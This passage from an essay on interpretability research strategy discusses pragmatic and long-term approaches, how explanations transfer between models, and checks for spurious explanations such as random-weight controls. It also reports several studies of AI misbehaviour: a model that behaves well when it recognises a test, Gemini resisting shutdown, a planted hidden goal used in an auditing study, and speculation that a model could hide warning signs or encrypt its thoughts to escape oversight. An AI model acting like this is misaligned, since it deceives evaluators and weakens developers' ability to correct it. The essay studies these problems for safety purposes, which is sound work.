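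Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the strategy but calls this advice incomplete. The advice leaves out who should check the task, when, and how they would notice that it had stopped tracking the goal. Researchers who check their own task have a reason to be satisfied with it. It would be better for other people to write a second set of tests, and for everyone to agree beforehand on what result would discredit the first.

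The problem is smaller when repairing a known failure than in most safety research. If the hospital wants its model to stop missing emergencies, then counting the emergencies it misses in new messages measures something close to that goal. The problem grows when researchers take success on today's model as evidence that a method will work on a much more capable one. They then have to show that the two models are similar in the relevant way, and they can't show that with a score on the task.

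### Whether measured success crowds out understanding

An intervention can improve a measured outcome without anyone learning how the model works. In the DeepMind team's favourite example, Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested. The team itself considers this a success of control more than of understanding. If funders and reviewers reward only such results, researchers will have little reason to find out why an intervention works.

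The team answers that a task can measure understanding. Researchers can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will alter a behaviour, or write inputs that should fool the model if their explanation is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places this view in the tradition of philosophical pragmatism, which judges ideas by their practical consequences. On that view, two explanations that support the same predictions and interventions are equally good, even if they otherwise differ. The paper warns that without discipline, researchers can claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about generalization. The team's answer therefore depends on the quality of the predictions, because a post-hoc explanation could pass a test that only restates the original failure in slightly different words.

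According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, is wary of focusing on objective tasks because he finds them useful as a final check but not much help during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of exploration, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Only then could they test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere had it started from a task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's group partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. The project is a good argument against requiring a task at the start, though the explanation still had to pass one later.

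### Failures with no known answer

Scoring a detector or an explanation requires knowing the right answer. The hospital's physicians can say which messages were urgent, but nobody can say with similar authority whether a model was trying to deceive its users. Boxo, in *Gerard Boxo's Shortform*, thinks probes are reasonable for jobs such as spotting attempts to get round a model's safety rules, but argues that we can't tell from text alone whether a probe for internal deception is right. Evaluating one will require advances in interpretability or in tests of behaviour.

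Researchers can get around this by planting the failure themselves. Marks and colleagues used fine-tuning to give a model a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. Marks and colleagues knew the answer, so they could score the attempts. But the researchers looking for the goal had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and Google DeepMind points out that some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Researchers can't count on finding such documents when a hidden goal has arisen by accident.

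A commenter under the DeepMind post prefers studying failures that researchers deliberately train into a model to studying natural ones, because the commenter expects future models to differ so much from present ones. For example, researchers can now extract secrets from some models by forcing the answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is". More capable models may learn to recognise this trick, so researchers could train a model to expect it and see which methods still work. The DeepMind team would accept an artificial model built for such a specific test, but it doubts that open-ended exploration of such models reveals much about real ones.

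People can also test an explanation by its predictions when they don't already know the correct answer. Nobody knew beforehand why Gemini resisted shutdown, but if it was confused, a clearer instruction should have helped, and anyone could check that. This method fails when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every test people can run. An honest model might behave the same today as one that hides its aims until it has more power, and the difference would appear only when it was too late to act on it.

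When even the best available task is poor, the team would usually wait for models to improve before studying the problem. It gives the example of deception in future models that may reason in vectors instead of words, which would leave no readable chain of thought. The team considers this problem extremely important but knows too little about what these models will look like to study them productively. Until someone finds a suitable task, the practical view offers no way to tell a correct explanation of that failure from a post-hoc story.

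## The long-term view that understanding pays off on later models

Some researchers would rather study the inner workings of networks now than wait for a suitable task, because they expect most of the benefit to come with models that nobody has built yet.

David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, gave his opinion of Google DeepMind's strategy at a workshop in December 2025. He used a story about glass, which he then published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). By 1600, glassmakers in Murano, Venice, were grinding their best glass into lenses and selling spectacles. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, increased its magnification from 3x to 20x, and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had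 no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles. He wants researchers also to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, whether or not the answers are useful. A reader objected to his post's account of Galileo, saying that Galileo studied the sky to settle great questions of his time, not out of idle curiosity. Bau agreed and edited the post. The Galileo story supports understanding for its own sake better than it supports the forecast that understanding will help with later models. Galileo's discovery changed what people believed about the planets but did not improve anyone's eyesight, and he made it with lenses that came from a practical trade.

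In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work and predicts that this understanding will pay off on later models. He compares much current safety work to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs again. Nobody knows when such a fix will stop working, but someone who knows why a fix works has a better idea of what would break it. Gao expects highly capable future systems to look very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond current models.

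Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of this research, described its purpose in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He warns that people can easily find evidence for a plausible idea about a network even when it is wrong. A probe may find a "dog detector" at a layer where the network detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog. Olah would start instead with circuits, small groups of connected features that people can check almost as they check mathematics. Researchers could then test larger claims against these circuits, as mathematicians can trace a theorem back to axioms, though they seldom do. Each feature that occurs in many networks would also give researchers "a stable foothold in the future models".

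### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses its projects. In a comment under its post, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict this before they had any theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

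Ngo had made a similar argument in 2023 in reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). Charbel-Raphaël answered that the argument proved too much, and that people can judge a line of research only by examining its particular prospects and difficulties. This is a fair reply, since the same argument would have supported Newton's years of alchemy. Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give rapid feedback, and he thought interpretability met this criterion. Another commenter mentioned a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which turned out to contain a representation of the board.

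In reply to the comment on DeepMind's strategy, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said he thought the vast majority of progress comes from less fundamental work, so people who believe such work can succeed should generally prefer it. Ngo accepted that less fundamental work might reduce the risks of AI but said this would take luck. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected science may produce the most important insights, but thinks curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its value justifies.

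Nobody in these exchanges had figures on how often undirected research succeeds. The claim about later models is easier to examine because it rests on four premises:

1. Mechanisms recur from one model to the next.
2. A patch expires with its model, while knowledge accumulates.
3. Some future failures won't show in a model's outputs, so developers will have no examples with which to train them away.
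4. The understanding will arrive in time.

### Whether mechanisms recur

Olah uses the term "universality" for the recurrence of features and circuits across networks. He imagines a world where every species had cells with entirely different parts. Biologists there would have little reason to study cells in general and might study only a few important species. If networks differ from one another in the same way, researchers will have to choose a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

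The evidence for universality is strongest in image models. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said his team had found curve detectors in essentially every vision model it had examined. For language models, *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites work showing that some neurons recur when researchers train GPT-2 several times, and the hypothesis that models represent the world more similarly as they grow. But repeated training runs of GPT-2 are an easy test, because they differ far less from one another than successive generations of commercial models do.

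Even when two models contain the same concept, researchers may have to find it separately in each. *What, Where, and How* points out that an SAE defines its features for one model only, so nothing links a feature in one model to its counterpart in another. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or a task.

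Some explanations fail when the task changes, even if the model stays the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took 136 pairs of variants of the same task and tested whether the circuit found on each variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In those 7 pairs, the circuits still shared many connections. Their median overlap was 0.45, where 1 means identical, against about 0.55 for the other pairs. The model may therefore use partly different mechanisms for the two variants rather than wholly separate ones. Still, an explanation that holds for only one version of a task is unlikely to hold for a new model.

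A more general explanation is more likely to apply to later models. In the hospital case, the claim that two particular attention heads carry too much information from the opening lines will apply only to the current model. The claim that models learn to rely on the first line when it usually states the problem could hold for as long as people train models on such messages. But the colleague might have reached the second conclusion just by reading the messages. Supporters of the long-term view therefore need explanations general enough to apply to later models but specific enough that nobody could have formed them without looking inside the model.

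### Whether patches expire and knowledge accumulates

When a model is replaced, the fixes that are lost are mainly those made inside the network. A steering direction, an edited weight or a set of LoRA weights is usually useless in a network with a different architecture. A prompt often works on the next model, perhaps with some rewording, and the hospital's fifty messages may well stay useful longer than anything else the two projects produced.

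Knowledge about a model can also become outdated. If the next model reads the whole message properly, the hospital no longer needs an explanation of why the old one didn't. The DeepMind team admits that much of what the field produces doesn't transfer, and suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant for years across architectures, such as superposition. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, may be a more durable finding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits their discovery with improving a different type of network.

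Developers who understand a failure might be able to predict when a fix will stop working, which they can't do from fifty messages. In Olah's example from physics, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas well enough until the gas condenses into liquid, and predicting that exception takes a theory of molecules. Similarly, an explanation of the hospital's failure might help developers predict which changes in training would bring it back. If it can't, they may as well keep the messages and test each new model on them.

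### How many later models an explanation serves

Suppose an explanation survives each change of model with probability *t*. The chance that it still holds for the first later model is *t*, for the second *t*², for the third *t*³, and so on. Adding these gives the average number of later models it serves:

*t* + *t*² + *t*³ + … = *t* / (1 − *t*).

The result is 9 at *t* = 0.9 but only 1 at *t* = 0.5. If only the next five models matter, the sum stops after five terms, and durability makes less difference.

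| Chance of surviving each change | Later models served, with no limit | Served among the next five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 4.7 |

The calculation assumes that *t* is the same at every change and that the changes are independent. In practice, a switch to a new architecture could invalidate many explanations at once. The calculation also assumes that an explanation never becomes valid again after it fails, that it is ready before the first change, and that all later models are equally important. The column with no limit assumes that new models will keep appearing forever. Most importantly, the calculation counts an explanation as useful for a model whenever the explanation still holds, even if the failure has gone or ordinary training removes it just as well. The 2026 survey lists the question of when insights transfer between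 models as an open problem, so any value of *t* is a guess.

The formula also shows why Ngo's argument could be right even if most research comes to nothing. Suppose that one explanation in ten has a survival rate of 0.98 and the other nine have a rate of 0.5. With no limit on the number of later models, the ten explanations serve 58 in total, and the durable one accounts for 49. If nobody can tell beforehand which one will last, it makes sense to fund all ten. But if only the next five models matter, the ten serve about 13 in total, and the durable one accounts for fewer than 5. Undirected research is therefore much more worthwhile when there is plenty of time.

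The fifty messages have a survival rate too. If it is also 0.9, the explanation lasts no longer than the messages, so it has to help each model more than they do to have an advantage.

### Failures that leave no examples

Developers can't collect examples of a failure they can't see. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Gao has the same problem in mind when he compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch the inside of a program while it runs. Without one, programmers have the program print a few values, which may mislead them about what it is doing.

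Commenters under Gao's post added that looking for warning signs has a limit, because if developers train a model to stop producing a sign of bad behaviour, it may learn to hide the sign. One commenter hoped that deeper understanding would be harder for a model to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the problem. Another suggested that in the worst case a model could encrypt its thoughts so that nobody could oversee them.

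Anthropic met a mild version of this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which its researchers steered away from recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, and steering raised it to roughly 8%. The outputs alone had been misleading, which gives the premise some support. But the researchers could correct this without fully understanding the model, and steering made the bad behaviour visible in the outputs, which gave developers examples to work with.

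This premise supports failure-targeted interpretability less than it first appears to, because that work starts from a known failure. The hospital's researcher, for example, had nothing to trace without messages the model had sorted wrongly. Hidden failures are a reason to understand a whole model, since a full inventory of its features could reveal aims nobody expected. Olah suggests that such an inventory might also help researchers show that a model will never lie. That claim has to cover inputs unlike any in their tests, and a complete set of features might give them something to check one by one. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative. By Amodei's figures, the inventory was at most about 3% complete in 2025. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

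One commenter under Gao's post doubted that anyone could complete the project because, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, models contain more detail than a person can take in. The commenter added that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If supporters settled for answers that were only more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter saw no reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted the work to continue because many of its methods seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

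Explaining visible failures may still be useful practice for finding hidden ones. The mechanism behind a lie that researchers catch today might also produce lies they miss later. That would require the mechanism to recur in a later model that is better at concealing it.

### Whether the understanding will come in time

Gao argues that progress has been quick. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLP blocks. By 2025 his team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It did this in new models trained to be easier to interpret, though he guesses that the methods can be extended to existing models.

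Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model that OpenAI released in 2018. He hopes to reach it and expects it to teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures his team can devise. Gao takes this to mean that the field has clear room to improve. It also means that methods must improve a great deal before anyone can apply this kind of understanding to the models people use.

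Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and by the dates he gave in 2025, interpretability would lose. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that an "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years, until 2030 to 2035. Even the closest of these dates, 2027 and 2030, are three years apart. One of his remedies is for the United States to limit chip exports to China and spend part of the resulting lead on interpretability, but he puts that lead at one or two years. He adds that partial progress still helps, because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. That is a sensible defence of the work, but by making it he gives up the claim that the full diagnosis will be ready when people first need it.

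The longer a study takes, the less likely its results are to still apply when it ends. If a study takes a year and the developer replaces the model every six months, the explanation must still hold after two changes by the time anyone can use it. If the chance of it holding through each change is *t* = 0.5, the chance of it holding through both is one in four.

Automated research could speed up the work of explaining models. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, guesses that the field has fewer than 150 full-time researchers, and reports promising results from AI agents that do part of the researchers' work. Goodfire has a commercial interest in being optimistic about the field. Olah would accept automation if it proved necessary, but he worries about relying on one AI system to audit another, because if both have the same fault, the audit may fail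 in exactly the cases where the other safeguards fail.

AI can also speed up building new models, and it will probably help more with whichever job is easier to check, building models or explaining them. Test scores show fairly quickly whether a new model is better, while a wrong explanation can look convincing for a long time. Unless researchers improve measures like Gao's enough for an automated system to use them to reject bad explanations, automation is likely to widen the gap between building models and understanding them.

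### What the view should predict

Some of the arguments for long-term research can't be refuted. Bau thinks questions about the nature of thought are worth asking whether or not the answers help with repairs, so failed repairs don't count against that view. No single failure can refute Ngo's argument about breakthroughs either, because a breakthrough could always come later. But the claim that understanding pays off on later models leads to predictions, several of which researchers could test within a few years.

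*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that the field mostly explained things after the fact and predicted little. To address this criticism, researchers could record their explanation of a failure before a developer releases its next model, and predict which inputs the new model will get wrong. People who had studied only the old model's outputs would make their own predictions. If mechanisms recur across models and the explanations capture them, the researchers' predictions should be more accurate, even when the new model has a different architecture.

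If knowledge accumulates, explaining a failure in the third model of a series should also take less time than explaining a similar one in the first, even after accounting for better tools. Gao's programme should first produce scores above zero on measures on which every current method fails, and then an interpretable GPT-1.

Amodei gave Anthropic's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal would be a real test only if people outside the company decided what counts as a problem and how many detections are enough. They could plant failures that don't show in ordinary use and compare interpretability teams with equally well-funded teams that see only the model's outputs. Missing the date would count against the premise about timing but would not show that mechanisms fail to recur in later models.

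The strongest evidence against the long-term view would be if researchers who had looked inside old models made no better predictions about new ones than people who hadn't. That would mean that whatever carried over from one model to the next was already visible from outside.

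## How a convincing explanation of a failure can be wrong

Sceptics, pragmatists and supporters of long-term research all need a way to tell a correct explanation from a post-hoc story. Both fit the failure already observed, so researchers have to test what else the explanation implies.

### Causes and post-hoc stories

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer helps people forecast a storm but doesn't explain it, since pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain. Low air pressure helps to explain the storm, because the storm would probably not have formed at higher pressure. A probe that reads urgency from the hospital model's activations may likewise help people predict what the model does without explaining it.

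Woodward also limits which changes count as a test. An intervention must change the suspected cause, and it must affect the outcome only through that cause. A drug trial breaks this rule if the patients recover because of extra attention from the nurses who hand out the pills. An explanation doesn't have to hold under every change, but it must hold under some, and an explanation that holds under more changes is better.

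Philosophers also distinguish between predicting a result and accommodating one that is already known. Mendeleev's periodic table accommodated the elements known to chemists in 1869. He also predicted the properties of elements missing from it, and chemists later found gallium and two others much as he had described them. John Maynard Keynes thought the same facts support a theory equally well whether they come before or after it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober replied in 2004 that people who already know the results can adjust a theory until it fits them, including their accidental features. A correct prediction is evidence that they haven't adjusted the theory in this way.

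Hitchcock and Sober's point applies strongly to neural networks. A researcher with fifty failing messages and thousands of features to choose from will almost always find some feature that the fifty share. Testing the feature on held-out messages, old or new, guards against mistaking a coincidence for an explanation. But a feature that predicts the failures may still not cause them, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

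### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour as if there could be only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, trained to compute XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1), had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

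They then ran every possible part of the network by itself, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

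A single circuit makes these numbers easier to understand. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a circuit with four hidden neurons, labelled here P, Q, R and S. P's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when only one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A researcher who counts the middle level as "on" reads P as "not both inputs are 1", and one who counts it as "off" reads P as "neither input is 1", and both descriptions are accurate. The table follows two readings that count the middle level of P as "on".

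| Inputs | P: not both | Q: neither | R: 0 only if P is 1 and Q is 0 | S: P or Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is always the opposite of R, so the output neuron could be computing "not R", in which case S does nothing. It could also be computing "S and not R", because S is 1 in both rows where R is 0. Both explanations predict the same output for every input the network can receive. To test them, a researcher can give the network inputs 0 and 1, which make R 0, and force S to 0 as well, a combination that never occurs in normal use. The output will stay at 1 if the neuron computes "not R" and drop to 0 if it computes "S and not R".

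When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which do many things, have fewer rival explanations. But part of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has run such an exhaustive search on a language model, because it would take far too much computation.

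Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each one predicts the behaviour and helps people control it. But it matters to someone repairing a failure when the explanations imply different repairs. For example, a researcher who believes that S does nothing would not think to edit it.

### Structure in networks that learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

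*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check on AI research. Researchers should apply their whole method to a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for, such as one with random weights, and see whether the method finds it anyway. In one experiment, researchers used probes to read from the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, and a word such as "terrible" can be enough to classify a review.

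The calculation behind this comparison is short. If *B* is the number of random networks and *r* is the number of them that score at least as well as the trained one, then

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (*B* + 1).

The value *p* is an upper limit on the chance of a result this good if training had made no difference. With 100 random networks, none of which match the trained one, *p* is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to bring *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05.

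Trained networks can pass the test. In Pythia-160M, a small model, a probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation when it read the input to the first layer. After the same inputs had gone through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than probes on the random layers, so the model had learned some geography beyond what was in its representations of single words.

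SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which words would activate the feature. In the largest model, the labels worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. They were close to useless only in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

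The trained and random models differed in some ways. In the smallest models, the labels did worse on the random versions. Features from random networks also tended to respond to only one or a few words, whereas features from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing real. But their result means that a feature labelled "medical emergency" can score well because it responds to the word "pain", even if the model has learned nothing about emergencies.

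Scores for whole SAEs can also mislead. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked several standard measures during SAE training. At some settings, two of them fell as training went on, so a researcher who trusted them would have preferred a barely trained SAE.

### Interventions that open a new pathway

Woodward's rule that an intervention must work only through the suspected cause is easy to break inside a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network that copies its input to its output. It has three hidden units. Unit A holds the input but has no connection to the output. Unit B is always 0. Unit C holds the input. The output is 2 × B + C, so it would change if B weren't 0.

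With an input of 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they hold 5, 0 and 5. Copying C from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should, because C is the unit the network uses.

Now suppose the researcher patches a direction that mixes A and B equally. A differs by 4 between the runs and B doesn't differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works just as well as the first, though A never affects the output and B is always 0 in normal use. The patch uses the difference in A to activate a pathway through B that is otherwise dormant.

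Makelov and colleagues found what they believe is the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is Mary. Swapping all the activations of one MLP block between two versions of the sentence strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Yet swapping a single direction within that block, found by an automated search, removed 46.7% of the preference. They then took away the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers, which should make no difference if the model really uses the direction. The effect fell to 13.5%. When they did the same to a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

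Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to unit C, which both sides accept as the real pathway in the copying network. C lost 80% of its effect, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5. A correct explanation can therefore fail the test. They also noted that swapping the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, whereas directions they had found in another model scored around 85%. They concluded that the search had found no relevant structure, so there was no illusion to explain.

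Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed answers is too strict a measure when several components share a job, because three components that each remove half of the model's preference would together reverse its answer. They had also conceded that the roles of the units in the copying network depend partly on how one describes the network. The test isn't conclusive, as Wu and colleagues say, but it is still suspicious that swapping a whole block does nothing useful while swapping one direction within it has a large effect. Any researcher who finds a promising direction can make that comparison.

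### Components that compensate

Removing a component can also mislead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so favors backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that some of the compensation needs no backup component. Networks rescale their activations before producing an output, so removing one contribution makes the others larger.

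A small effect from an ablation can mean either that the component did little or that the rest of the network compensated for its removal. The online notes *Causal Interventions* recommend treating such an effect as a lower bound on the component's contribution, and removing the suspected backup together with the component.

Permanent duplicates in a network can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either copy is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so a test that keeps one and deletes the other will accept either as the full explanation. Preferring the smallest explanation makes this worse, because it rules out the correct one, which includes both copies. A researcher can reveal the omitted copy by setting it to 1 while the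 input is 0. The output becomes 1, which an explanation that mentions only the other copy can't account for. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the pathways.

### Five tests for an explanation

These experiments suggest five tests that researchers can apply to almost any explanation of a failure.

1. **A random control of equal size.** Interventions need the kind of control that Basu and colleagues ran in their triage study. For probes and SAE labels, the control is a network with random weights.
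2. **Prediction on held-out cases.** The researcher writes down which new inputs will fail before running the model on them.
3. **A rival explanation.** The researcher finds another explanation that fits the known failures, and then a case where the two disagree. If no ordinary input will do, the case has to be an intervention, as with neuron S.
4. **Specificity.** This is the criterion that Orgad and colleagues set for repairs, applied here to the supposed cause.
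5. **A changed format.** The explanation should still hold when the same content arrives in a different form.

Suppose the hospital's researcher concludes that two attention heads respond to politeness in the opening lines and push the model towards "routine". The main evidence is that overwriting these heads with activations from correctly sorted messages fixes 60 of 100 missed emergencies, none of which the researcher used to find the heads. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

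The researcher tries 20 random pairs of heads from the same layers, with changes of the same size. The best random pair fixes 18 emergencies, so *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The two heads probably are involved in the failure.

The researcher then predicts that, in a new set of messages, the model will miss more emergencies when the message opens politely than when it is blunt. As predicted, the model misses 40 out of 100 emergencies in the polite messages and 8 out of 100 in the blunt ones.

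But the colleague suggests that the model misses emergencies that come late in a message, whether or not the message is polite. Patients who begin politely usually take longer to mention the emergency, so both explanations predict the results so far. To test which is right, the colleague writes polite messages that mention the emergency at once, and blunt ones that mention it only after an insurance number and an address. The table shows how many emergencies out of 100 the model misses.

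| Opening | Emergency in the first line | Emergency several lines down |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 9 | 41 |
| Blunt | 8 | 39 |

Politeness makes almost no difference. The researcher's prediction was correct only because politeness and delay went together in the new messages, as they had in the old ones.

The researcher now proposes that the two heads carry the first line, whether or not it is polite. This explanation fits everything in the table, but it was devised to fit those results, so it needs to be tested with new predictions. If it is right, weakening the heads should make the first line matter less. Weakening them does have this effect, but the model also begins to confuse requests for appointments with requests for prescriptions when patients state the request in the first line. This supports the idea that the heads carry first lines in general, but it also means that they are not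 specific to urgency, so editing them would be a poor repair.

Finally, the researcher puts the same messages into an online form with numbered boxes. The model still misses emergencies mentioned late, but overwriting the two heads now fixes only 6 out of 100, no more than overwriting a random pair does. Some other part of the network must produce the same error in forms. The two heads therefore explain the error only in ordinary messages, while the colleague's simpler observation, which required no access to the network, holds for both formats.

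### What a successful or failed fix proves

The researcher's intervention fixed 60 of 100 emergencies even though the explanation behind it was wrong. The two heads contributed to the failure, but they had nothing to do with politeness. In other cases, an explanation may even be wrong about the location. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction has nearly the same effect as a common way of editing a fact in a model's weights. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the fact was never stored. They offer this as a reason for an earlier finding by Peter Hase and others that these edits can succeed whether or not the fact is in the weights being edited.

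A fix can also fail even when the explanation is right. Doctors may know which gene causes a disease and still be unable to treat it. In a network, other components may compensate for the change, or the researcher may have made the change too strong or too weak, or used a method that also disturbs other parts of the network. But if researchers blame every failed fix on compensation, no result can refute the explanation. A researcher who suspects compensation should name the component likely to be compensating and disable it too. If the model's failure still persists, the explanation becomes much harder to defend.

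A successful fix is stronger evidence for an explanation when wrong explanations rarely lead to successful fixes. Suppose an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that fixes succeed 80% of the time when based on a right explanation and 40% of the time when based on a wrong one. A success then raises the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to 80 / (80 + 40), or 67%. A failure lowers it to 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. If stricter controls cut the success rate for wrong explanations to 10%, a success raises the probability to 89%. Compensation makes a failed fix weaker evidence against an explanation. If it is so common that only half of right explanations lead to a successful fix, and the rate for wrong ones is still 40%, a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 45%.

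## Whether locating a failure shows how to repair it

Researchers who know where in a network a behaviour comes from may still not know where to change it. Most early evidence on this comes from attempts to change facts that models have learned.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and others introduced ROME, a method that replaces one fact in a language model by changing weights in a single MLP block. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose the block. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. They then copy the original activations back in at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, those layers have a tracing effect of one half:

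(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

On average, the effects were largest in fairly early layers, so Meng and his colleagues made their edits there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at each of nine layers. Edits at layer 6 tended to work slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have worked better if tracing shows where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

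ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. On this measure, the location of an edit hardly matters, but these percentages don't show that tracing identifies the wrong places.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, a second model and a second dataset, and when they scored edits on paraphrases and on related facts that should have stayed the same. They also made the editing task more like tracing, for example by erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to produce it from a noisy prompt. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because information about a subject builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the information is during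 a normal run, which may not be the best place to change it.

### Editing where the information enters

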